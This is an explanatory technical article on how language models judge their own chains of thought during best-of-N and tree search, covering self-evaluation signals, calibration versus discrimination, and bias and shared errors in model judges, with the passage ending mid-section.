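# How reliably language models judge their own reasoning when they search over chains of thought

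## How a model searches over chains of thought and judges them itself

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Because it picks each token partly at random, the same model can produce many different lines of reasoning for one problem, only some of which end in the right answer. Anyone who samples more than one needs a way to choose between them. A common way is to ask the model itself which attempts look right, which researchers call self-evaluation.

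Self-evaluation is appealing largely because it needs no labelled data or second model. But the judgments are noisy, and a model will sometimes approve wrong reasoning or reject correct reasoning. Researchers in 2024 described this problem as widespread but little studied. How much harm a bad judgment does depends on the procedure that uses it, especially on whether the model judges its reasoning along the way or only at the end.

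### Chains of thought and repeated sampling

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a "chain of thought" as a series of intermediate steps, written in ordinary language, that leads to an answer. In the paper's opening example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Asked to answer at once, a model replied 27. When the prompt included a worked example with its steps written out, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer. The steps helped only when they came before the answer. When the model gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards, it did about as well as with no reasoning.

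Wei and colleagues also read 100 chains that LaMDA, a Google model, had written for grade-school word problems. Of the 50 with the right final answer, 48 were sound and two had reached it by coincidence. Experiments on reasoning usually count a chain as correct when its final answer is correct, so they accept a few faulty chains. Of the 50 with a wrong answer, 46% were almost correct, with only an arithmetic error, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. A model that judges chains therefore often has to find a single error in otherwise sound reasoning.

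A model can produce different chains for the same problem, depending on how it picks tokens. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it produces a single chain. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so one unusual draw early on can lead to a different solution.

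The Game of 24 shows this on a small scale. The player must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one chain might begin with 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13, and go on to 6 × (13 − 9) = 24. Another might begin with 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. No combination of those three numbers gives 24, so this chain has failed at its first step, even though the arithmetic in that step is correct.

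With enough samples, the model will probably solve the puzzle at least once. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves. For a single problem, coverage is the probability that at least one of N sampled chains is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N if each chain succeeds independently with probability p. A model that solves 4, 9, 10, 13 one time in twenty has a coverage of 5% with one chain, 64% with twenty and over 99% with a hundred.

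In code generation, the same quantity is called pass@k, where k is the number of samples. Brown and colleagues estimate it by generating a larger pool of N chains, counting the c correct ones, and computing the chance that k chains drawn at random from the pool include at least one correct chain: 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k). With two correct chains in a pool of ten, three draws give 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

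High coverage is of little use without a way to tell which chain is correct. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, from 82.9% with 100 chains to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the better of the standard selection methods they tried improved only from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy. With 10,000 chains, the model had written a correct answer to nearly every problem, but the selection method returned a wrong one for more than half of them.

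### Majority vote, best-of-N and tree search

The simplest selection method is a majority vote over final answers, which requires no judgment of the chains. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains per problem, discarded the reasoning and returned the most frequent answer. They called this self-consistency. The method assumes that correct chains, even when they take different routes, agree on the answer more often than wrong chains do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%.

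Wang and colleagues then weighted each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain, adjusted for length. Accuracy was 74.1%, no better than counting all votes equally, because the model gave nearly the same probability to all its chains. They concluded that the model could not distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions, at least by this measure. This gave researchers a reason to ask the model in words whether a solution was correct.

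Majority vote also requires answers one can count. In the Game of 24, every chain has the same target number, and only the expressions differ. Both (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) and 4 × (9 + 10 − 13) solve the puzzle, but a vote over expressions would count them as different answers.

Best-of-N chooses an answer by score instead of by vote count. The model writes N chains, and an evaluator, which can be a model or a program, scores each chain once, after it is finished. The procedure then returns the chain with the highest score. Unlike a vote, it can return an answer that only one chain reached, whether that answer is right or wrong.

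Tree search uses the evaluator earlier, on unfinished chains. The model proposes several possible next steps, the evaluator scores each resulting chain, and the search continues some and drops or postpones the rest. This repeats until chains reach an answer, and the system must then still choose among the finished ones. Beam search, a common version, keeps the W best unfinished chains at every level and tries b continuations of each. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* that the number of evaluations grows as W × b × d for chains of d steps, and that the search cannot return to a chain it has pruned. In a three-step game, keeping five chains and trying six continuations of each requires up to 90 evaluations.

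Monte Carlo tree search can return to an earlier point if a line of reasoning starts to score badly. It repeatedly selects a branch, favoring those whose chains have a high average score and those it has seldom visited, then adds a step, scores the result and passes the score back up the branch. The tree can grow exponentially with depth, so a limited search budget can run out on the early steps. Xu and colleagues reserve the term "tree search" for methods that can backtrack and class beam search with best-of-N, though many researchers call beam search a tree search too.

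Tree search is meant to save computation by abandoning bad chains before the model finishes writing them. According to *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, a 2026 paper on search with a verifier, tree search can need fewer samples than best-of-N when the score at each step is informative. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends Monte Carlo tree search for complex problems only with a scoring model that is at least 90% accurate, which is a demanding standard for judging unfinished chains.

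### The model as its own evaluator

Two methods from 2023 established the practice of having the generating model supply these scores. Yao and colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts, in which one model proposes the next steps and then, under a different prompt, judges the state each step leads to. In the Game of 24, the model rates the chance of reaching 24 from the remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The search converts these ratings to numbers and keeps the best-rated states, usually five. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style account, illustrates the method with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 and three candidate steps at each level. GPT-4 solved 4% of the games with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with Tree of Thoughts.

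That jump made the method famous, but self-evaluation does not explain all of it. The search generates far more text than a single chain does, and the game has an exact test of success. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, separates the evaluation of partial solutions from the goal test, which decides whether a finished solution is valid, and notes that some earlier accounts conflate the two. In the Game of 24, a few lines of code can perform the goal test by calculating the expression, so the model's evaluations only had to guide the search. Code can't perform that test in the creative-writing task that Yao and colleagues also used, and the model judged the finished text as well.

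*Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to word problems and commonsense questions. After writing each step, the model answers a multiple-choice question, in a second prompt, about whether the step is correct. The probability it gives to option A, "correct", is the confidence C. A chain's score is the product, over all its steps, of P^λ × C^(1−λ), where P is the probability the model gave to the step when writing it. The score depends only on P when λ = 1 and only on C when λ = 0. The search then chooses which chains to keep at random, favouring high scores, so that they do not all resemble one another.

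Compared with majority vote, the method raised the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model for code, from 80.4% to 85.5% on GSM8K and from 58.6% to 64.2% on the algebra problems of AQuA. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, it raised accuracy from 73.2% with a single chain to 77.2%. The GSM8K result used about 550,000 tokens per problem, against 7,400 for majority vote. When Xie and colleagues returned one chain from the search, they got 80.2% with 27,700 tokens, so majority vote did as well with about a quarter of the tokens. A less token-intensive configuration with Llama-2 13B compared better with majority vote, scoring 46.1% on GSM8K against 41.8% while using slightly fewer tokens. On commonsense questions, the method did worse than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting when token use was matched. It also gained almost nothing where the model was already confident, because the candidate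 steps were then too similar for any evaluator to improve the choice among them.

Later methods keep the self-evaluation but change the search. *SELT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs Monte Carlo tree search using the model's own scores, with no separately trained scorer. *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) goes further and lets the model decide at each step whether to continue or return to an earlier alternative. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues used two Qwen3 models "as their own verifiers" because, they said, these models can judge effectively. Other researchers instead ask the model which of two chains is better.

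### What one wrong judgment does

Suppose a model playing with 4, 9, 10 and 13 proposes six first steps and then judges each resulting state. The verdicts in the last column are invented for illustration, but the rest of the table is arithmetic.

| First step | Numbers left | Leads to 24? | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, 6 × (13 − 9) | Promising |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, 4 × (10 − 4) | Not promising |
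| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No | Promising |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | No | Not promising |
| 4 + 10 = 14 | 9, 13, 14 | No | Not promising |
| 4 + 13 = 17 | 9, 10, 17 | No | Not promising |

The true-positive rate is the share of correct chains that the evaluator accepts. An unfinished chain counts as correct if a solution can still be reached from it. Two of the six states qualify and the model accepts one of them, so the rate is 1/2. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong chains that the evaluator accepts. The model accepts one of the four wrong chains, so this rate is 1/4. The two rates need to be read together, because a model that called every state promising would have a true-positive rate of 1 without distinguishing correct chains from wrong ones. Its false-positive rate would also be 1.

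If the search keeps two states, 6, 9, 13 and 10, 13, 13, it wastes half its effort on the second but can still find the solution, despite having mistakenly rejected 4, 4, 10. If it keeps only one and the model rates 10, 13, 13 more highly, the search cannot solve the puzzle. The model may continue with 13 + 13 = 26 and 26 − 10 = 16, or with 10 + 13 = 23 and 23 + 13 = 36, but no continuation makes 24, so coverage below that state is zero for any number of samples N. Best-of-N with the same model would have avoided this particular risk, because it lets a chain that starts with 10 − 4 finish before comparing it with one that starts with 4 + 9.

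### Self-evaluation, trained verifiers and sound checkers

The verdicts in the table are self-evaluation because they came from the same model that proposed the steps. This would still be true with a different prompt, or with a probability used in place of a written verdict.

A trained verifier is a separate model trained on labelled examples to score chains. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) divides such verifiers into outcome reward models, which score finished chains, and process reward models, which estimate how likely an unfinished chain is to end in a correct answer. Labelling the examples can take a lot of work. One well-known process reward model learned from 800,000 reasoning steps that people had marked by hand. Xu and colleagues tested their search with a trained verifier scoring a Llama model's chains and with the Qwen3 models scoring their own.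 Trained verifiers still make mistakes, and in Brown and colleagues' experiment, trained scorers were among the selection methods that stopped improving near 41%.

A sound checker is a program that accepts only correct answers, so its false-positive rate is zero. Examples are a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies each step of a formal proof, and a calculator that tests whether an expression equals 24 and uses each number once. If the checker also recognises every correct answer, accuracy equals coverage, so any coverage gained by sampling more raises accuracy by the same amount. Software tests are close to sound, but they cover only the cases their writers thought of. Using tests to measure success, Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of real programming issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250.

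Many searches combine these evaluators, with the model judging unfinished chains and a program testing finished ones. The program can reject wrong answers, but it can't recover good chains the model has already discarded. If the search has kept only 10, 13, 13, a calculator will reject every final expression, and the user will learn that the search failed. If the model judges the finished chains too, it may approve one of them and present the user with a wrong answer.

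## The kinds of self-evaluation and what each one measures

One can ask a model whether its chain of thought is correct and use the probability it gives to "yes", ask it for a written score, or have it write a critique before giving a verdict. One can also use the probabilities the model computed while writing the chain, without asking it anything. These signals measure different things, and one that is good for choosing among chains can be poor for deciding whether to trust the chosen chain.

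### The probability of "yes"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with an answer it had sampled earlier and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The prompt ended just before the letter, so they could read the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True), without having the model write anything. For GSM8K word problems, the proposed answer was a whole written solution, so the method can be applied to chains of thought as well as short answers.

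A model may spread its "yes" over several tokens, such as "True" and "TRUE". Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of these variants, does the same for "False", and computes

P(True) = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False)).

If the variants of "True" have a combined probability of 0.45 and those of "False" 0.15, the score is 0.75. The calculation excludes the other 0.40, which went to unrelated tokens.

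The largest model that Kadavath and colleagues tested, with 52 billion parameters, was right far more often when P(True) was above 0.5 than it was overall. Without examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 0.5. Adding examples brought the scores closer to how often the answers were correct, but did much less to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Models of every size also judged answers from smaller models more accurately, perhaps because a model already rates its own answers as likely.

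Phalod compared P(True) with the average log-probability of the chosen answer, a signal that takes less compute to get, on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a correct answer from Qwen-7B outscored a wrong one 55.5% of the time by log-probability and 88.6% of the time by P(True). On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, P(True) raised the rate only from 59.3% to 66.7%. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model on TruthfulQA, P(True) lowered it from 61.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing. These were small models judging short answers, so the results may not hold for long chains, but they are a reason to test P(True) on each model and task before relying on it.

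### Written scores and critiques

A written score, such as a whole number from 1 to 10, is the easiest signal to collect because it needs no access to token probabilities. It is also coarse: if a model grades 64 chains on that scale, at least seven must share a grade. When several chains tie for the top grade, best-of-N needs another way to choose between them.

Asking for a score can also change the answer. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, a 2026 paper on when to let a model act without review, compared replies that included a self-score with replies that did not. On questions outside the original domain, accuracy was 60.4% with the score and 65.4% without it. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, avoid this by requesting the score only after the model has finished its chain. The request takes about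 20 tokens.

With a critique, the model first writes an assessment of the chain, which may point to a particular step, and then gives its verdict. The overall probability of "yes" is then an average over all the critiques the model might have written:

P(yes | chain) = Σ P(critique | chain) × P(yes | chain, critique).

Each run samples a new critique, so two runs may reach opposite verdicts. The probability of "yes" at the end of one critique doesn't show this variation, because a model that has just described an error will usually give "no" a high probability. The same problem arises with reasoning models even when the prompt asks only for True or False, because they write at length before answering. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) notes that their first token is often a special marker, so a program has to look later in the output for the verdict.

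The evidence that writing first helps is indirect because it comes from models that reason about a question and then state their confidence, not from models that criticise a finished chain. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable non-reasoning models on knowledge questions, and that non-reasoning models improved when examples led them to reason slowly. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence stated before and after solving a problem. Calibration was generally better after solving, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's was substantially worse on logic problems.

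### Confidence read from token probabilities

The simplest signal of this kind is the average log-probability of the tokens in the chain. It depends only on the tokens the model happened to draw. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, use the whole distribution at each position instead. For a chain of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, where pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at position i, they define

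self-certainty = −(1/(n × V)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢ(j)).

Self-certainty is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between a uniform distribution and the model's next-token distribution. It is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the probability concentrates on a few tokens.

Self-certainty measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are, regardless of which token it draws. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. If the model draws one of the 1% tokens in the second case, the log-probability of the chain drops sharply, but self-certainty at that position is still 2.08.

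Kang and colleagues sampled up to 64 chains per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and returned the one with the highest self-certainty. On MATH this gave 54.63% accuracy with eight chains and 56.70% with 64, against 49.1% for the first chain that contained an answer. When they chose by average log-probability instead, more chains lowered accuracy from 53.34% to 51.96%. Majority vote over 64 chains did better than either method, with 63.40%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with no matching answers to count, choosing by self-certainty gave 21.90% accuracy, against 18.14% for a random chain.

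The formula does not refer to logic. Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether such scores respond to it in *Reasoning or Fluency?*. They took ten chains per problem and recomputed the scores with each step cut off from the steps before it, so that the evaluator could not tell whether one step followed from another. Averaged over five benchmarks and three confidence measures, selection accuracy fell from 51.77% to 49.98% for Qwen3-8B, from 32.02% to 29.70% for a Llama model, and from 32.35% to 32.11% for a Phi model.

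Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mostly track fluency. That is probably right for much of the signal, though their results vary more than this suggests. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 52.02% to 45.45%. On MATH-500 it stayed above 95% throughout, but when nearly every chain is correct, choosing by even a useless score will usually give a correct one.

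### Whether a chain is correct and whether it will be

Any of these signals can be applied to an unfinished chain, but "is this correct?" then becomes ambiguous. It can mean either that the steps so far are valid or that the chain will end in the right answer. In the Game of 24, the step 4 + 9 = 13 is valid but can leave no way to reach 24. Xie and colleagues prompt the model to judge the step, whereas in Tree of Thoughts the model judges how likely the state is to lead to a solution. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) draws another distinction, between whether the model will be correct if it continues and whether it would be correct if it stopped and answered now.

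The prospects of an unfinished chain have an exact definition. Let s be the problem and the steps so far, and let π be the policy, meaning whatever procedure writes the rest. The value of s is the expected correctness of the final answer over all the continuations π might produce:

V(s) = E[1 if the final answer is correct, 0 if not | s, π].

The value is the probability that π finishes the chain correctly, so it depends on π. If π is a program that tries every combination, it always makes 24 from the numbers 6, 9 and 13, as 6 × (13 − 9), so the value is 1. If π instead picks two numbers at random and combines them by a random choice of sum, product, either difference or either quotient, there are 18 possible first moves and six second moves. One of these 108 sequences makes 24, so the value is 1/108. From 4, 4 and 10 it is 2/108, because either 4 can be subtracted from the 10. The random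 player is therefore twice as likely to succeed from the second state, although the program always succeeds from both.

A language model falls somewhere between these extremes, and a very capable one can make the value uninformative. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) train verifiers to score steps, and in *Rewarding Progress* they describe a strong model that finishes a problem correctly from both a good step and a bad one. Its success rate is the same after both, so that rate can't show which step helped. They score how much each step changes the value, measured with a different model from the one that wrote the step, and find that a weaker model can sometimes work better for this than a stronger one.

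To estimate a state's value, one samples K continuations and calculates the share that succeed. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) contrasts this share with a "hard" estimate, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds. With eight independent continuations, the hard estimate has an 83% chance of being 1 for a state with a value of 0.2, and a 99.6% chance for a state with a value of 0.5. The hard estimate suits a search that will try eight continuations and has a sound checker to recognise a success, but the share is a better guide if the search will write only one.

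In self-evaluation, a model tries to predict the value of a chain without sampling any continuations. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate, before it wrote anything, the probability that it would answer a given question correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know", and it amounts to the value of an empty chain. They built the training data by sampling 30 answers per question. A model trained only on trivia predicted its success well on new trivia questions but much less well on GSM8K.

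### Ranking chains and trusting their scores

A score can fail at discrimination, calibration, or both. It discriminates well if correct chains score higher than wrong ones, and it is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the chains that score 0.8 are correct.

Suppose a model writes four chains for one problem and gives the two correct ones 0.04 and 0.03 and the two wrong ones 0.02 and 0.01. The scores are very poorly calibrated, since half the chains are correct but the average score is 0.025. They still rank both correct chains above both wrong ones, so best-of-N will return a correct chain. Taubenfeld and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which a model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and gives every chain 0.95 on an easy question and 0.05 on a hard one. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they are useless for choosing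 among chains for the same question because those chains all get the same score.

Selecting a chain for one problem therefore requires scores that discriminate between that problem's chains. Calibration doesn't affect the choice, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores selects the same chain. Calibration also doesn't matter when the model compares two chains directly, because the comparison produces an order and no probability.

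An acceptance threshold and a rule that stops sampling once a chain scores above 0.9 both compare a score with a fixed number, so a given score has to mean the same thing from one problem to the next. If the scores are calibrated, at least 90% of the chains scoring above 0.9 are correct on average. In the easy-and-hard example, a threshold of 0.5 would accept the chains for easy questions and reject the rest, which is what a user who wants reliable answers needs. Calibration is not enough even for these uses, because a model that scored every chain at the model's average accuracy would be calibrated, but any threshold would accept either all the chains or none. Someone with labelled problems can also use uncalibrated scores, by choosing the threshold that gives the desired accuracy on those problems.

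Taubenfeld and colleagues measured both properties for nine models on four sets of reasoning problems. They then used each signal to weight a majority vote over ten chains and counted how many chains an unweighted vote needed to match the weighted one.

| Signal | Calibration error (lower is better) | Correct chain outscores wrong one, same question | Chains an unweighted vote needs to match ten |
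|---|---|---|---|
| Written 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Written 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the chain | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated signal, a written 0 or 1, was the least useful for selection. The signals' order of usefulness matches the third column exactly. Even P(True) ranked the correct chain higher in fewer than two-thirds of pairs, so a single comparison is weak evidence.

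### Chains that are confidently wrong

Best-of-N can return a wrong answer if just one wrong chain gets the highest score. Kang and colleagues give an example in which glasses cost $5 each, every second glass costs 60% of that, and the buyer wants 16 glasses. The right answer is $64. Of six chains, the one with the highest self-certainty, 17.13, treated the discount as a geometric series and gave 12.5. Two correct chains scored 16.94 and 16.36. Majority vote also failed, because the other three chains all gave 50.

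Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, found that high confidence in wrong chains is common on hard problems. They measured the confidence of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on LiveCodeBench. Correct chains had higher average confidence over all problems. But on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, average confidence was 9.03 for wrong chains and 8.79 for correct ones, and some wrong chains scored far above the rest.

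Their explanation is that high confidence from the start often marks a failure to explore, where the model settles on one approach before considering others. They therefore reward confidence at the end of a chain and penalise it at the beginning:

consilience = final confidence − α × initial confidence.

Each term averages token confidence over a window, usually 20% of the chain, after skipping the first 5%. Token confidence is the negative mean log-probability of the five most likely tokens, and α is 3. Kong and colleagues chose these settings using Qwen on LiveCodeBench and kept them for the other tests. They generated 256 chains for each problem, drew 64 at random and returned the one with the highest score. They repeated this draw and selection ten times. The results below are for consilience applied only to the reasoning, not the final answer. HMMT is a mathematics competition.

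| Test and model | Random chain | Highest mean confidence | Highest consilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 65.7% | 64.5% | 69.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B | 80.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 47.8% | 54.9% | 54.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen | 55.3% | 53.2% | 58.7% |
| HMMT, GPT-OSS-20B | 76.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| HMMT, Qwen | 52.6% | 45.3% | 52.0% |
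| GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B | 71.8% | 71.7% | 72.0% |

Choosing the most confident chain was worse than choosing at random in six of the seven cases. Consilience beat random choice in six, but several gains were small, and the HMMT figures vary by about three points between draws. The version that scores the whole output did worse than random for GPT-OSS-120B on LiveCodeBench, at 62.2%.

The improvement came mostly on harder problems, as Kong and colleagues expected. On the hardest third of LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 17.2% with consilience, compared with 13.4% with mean confidence. On the middle third, it scored 88.6% compared with 74.9%, and on the easiest third there was almost no difference. On problems solved less than 20% of the time, consilience ranked a correct chain above a wrong one about 61% of the time, while mean confidence did so no more often than chance. This supports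 the link between early confidence and error, but the explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiments did not test whether making a model explore more reduces its errors.

Majority voting still works much better when answers can be counted. In a separate comparison on HMMT with GPT-OSS-20B, it reached 92.7%, compared with 78.0% for picking a single chain by consilience. Consilience is more useful for code, including repairs to real software, where it raised the share of issues GPT-OSS-120B resolved from 23.0% to 26.9%.

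## Random error, bias and errors shared with the generator

A model may accept a wrong chain because of random error on that call, because it accepts almost any chain, or because it repeats the mistake it made while writing the chain. Researchers tend to call all three noise, but asking the model again only helps with random error.

### What each error is and how to detect it

Random error is the part of a verdict that changes when someone asks the same question again or words it differently. Researchers can measure it without knowing the correct answers, by giving the evaluator the same chain many times, in several wordings, and checking how much the verdicts vary.

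Bias moves scores in one direction across many chains, for example towards acceptance or in favour of long chains. One way to detect it is to compare verdicts with known answers. An evaluator leans towards acceptance if it accepts wrong chains much more often than it rejects correct ones. Another way is to make an edit that can't affect whether the answer is right, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, and check whether the verdicts change.

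A shared error occurs when the evaluator accepts a mistake for the same reason the generator made it. A high acceptance rate is not enough to show this, because a lenient evaluator also accepts many mistakes. Testing for shared errors requires several models, each judging wrong chains from all of them. The analysis must then adjust for how lenient each evaluator is and how convincing each generator's errors are. If a model still accepts its own wrong chains unusually often, its failures as evaluator and generator are linked. The link could come from something other than shared errors, such as a bias toward the model's own style, so identifying the cause takes further work.

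### Averaging repeated calls in the Game of 24

Suppose the model evaluates three states that can arise from 4, 9, 10 and 13. It rates 4, 4, 10 as promising in 80% of calls, because it usually finds 4 × (10 − 4) but sometimes misses it. It also tends to rate states as promising when it can't quickly rule them out, so it gives that rating to the dead end 5, 10, 13 in 70% of calls.

The state 10, 13, 13 is also a dead end, but here a specific error leads the model to accept it. The model chose the step 4 + 9 = 13 based on the expression 10 + 13 + 13/13 = 24, which uses three 13s when only two are left. As evaluator, it produces the same expression with the same error and accepts the state in 95% of calls.

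These percentages are invented. The last column follows from them if the calls are independent and the search takes the majority verdict of nine.

| State | Leads to 24? | Main error | One call is wrong | Majority of nine is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 10 | Yes | Random | 20% | 2% |
| 5, 10, 13 | No | Bias towards acceptance | 70% | 90% |
| 10, 13, 13 | No | Shared with the generator | 95% | Over 99.9% |

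Taking a majority vote over repeated calls makes the result more likely to match the verdict the model usually gives, which helps only if that verdict is right. Similarly, averaging k independent scores divides the variance by k but leaves the expected value unchanged, so if the model overrates a state on average, averaging a hundred calls doesn't correct the error.

A stricter threshold can correct an evaluator that is too lenient overall. It would not help with 10, 13, 13, because any threshold high enough to reject that state would also reject 4, 4, 10, which the model accepts less often. An evaluator that doesn't make the same mistake would reject 10, 13, 13, and a sound checker would reject the finished expression.

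### How much verdicts change on repetition

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five language models chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model. The original researchers had run the test more than once for 29 pairings of writer and judge. The share of choices favouring the model's text typically differed by about one percentage point between runs, but for GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's film summaries it ranged from 54% to 70%. Each share averages hundreds of choices, which hides most of the random error in single verdicts.

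The order of the two texts had a much larger effect. Judges chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run, and position decided 40% of the items in the median run. Within one order this is a bias, so asking again in the same order would not remove it. Showing each pair in both orders stops the bias from favouring either text, but the bias still pulls the result towards an even split.

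### Bias towards acceptance and fluent reasoning

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues had six small vision-language models answer medical questions and then judge their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones. The 71% figure is not a safe estimate for mathematics, because the models Jin and colleagues compared were 22 to 34 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers about medical images than about ordinary images.

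Showing a judge the chain of thought behind an answer can make it more lenient. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked models to judge answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. One test used 140 answers by Qwen3-8B to MATH-500 problems, 70 right and 70 wrong. The table converts the published percentages into counts out of 70.

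| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with chain | Right answers rejected: answer only | Right answers rejected: with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37 | 59 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 49 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 38 | 2 | 15 |

Seeing the chain of thought can make a judge less accurate, even though the chain contains the error the judge needs to find. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers with its reasoning shown, it accepted all but 11 of the wrong ones, and its overall accuracy fell from 67.9% to 57.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter with both right and wrong answers. Tu and colleagues had the judges give a verdict without writing any reasoning of their own, so judges that write a critique first may do better.

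Stronger judges were also vulnerable to persuasive chains. On factual questions answered by DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o accepted about 17% of the wrong answers when it saw only the answer and 87% when it also saw the chain. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate rose from 12% to 63%.

Tu and colleagues tested what the judges were responding to by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences, on topics such as the Earth's orbit and the number of bones in the body, into chains by Qwen3-8B without changing the answers. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the sentences came at the beginning, and to 39.2% when they came at the end. The experiment shows that judges accept smooth reasoning more often even when the answer is no more likely to be right, though a judge might reasonably distrust a chain that starts with irrelevant facts.

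Using a panel of different models may not remove such biases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that combining judges and reversing the order of texts reduce variation between verdicts but leave any bias the judges share. When model judges rated how verbose replies were, their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with reply length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

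### Judging oneself, one's family and other families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* to test whether a model's relation to the generator affects how well it judges. They used 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Four were reasoning models from DeepSeek, and the rest were base and post-trained versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Post-training is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason.

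The models worked on nine sets of problems. Three were synthetic sets of 3SAT logic puzzles, Sudoku and matrix multiplication. The others were GSM8K, the AIME mathematics competition, GPQA, commonsense questions, and the science and social-science parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each model reasoned in writing before answering a problem and before judging a solution "correct" or "incorrect".

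Lu and colleagues compared self-evaluation with same-family evaluation, in which a model judges solutions by other sizes of the same model, and cross-family evaluation, in which it judges those of other families. They measured the benefit as

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct.

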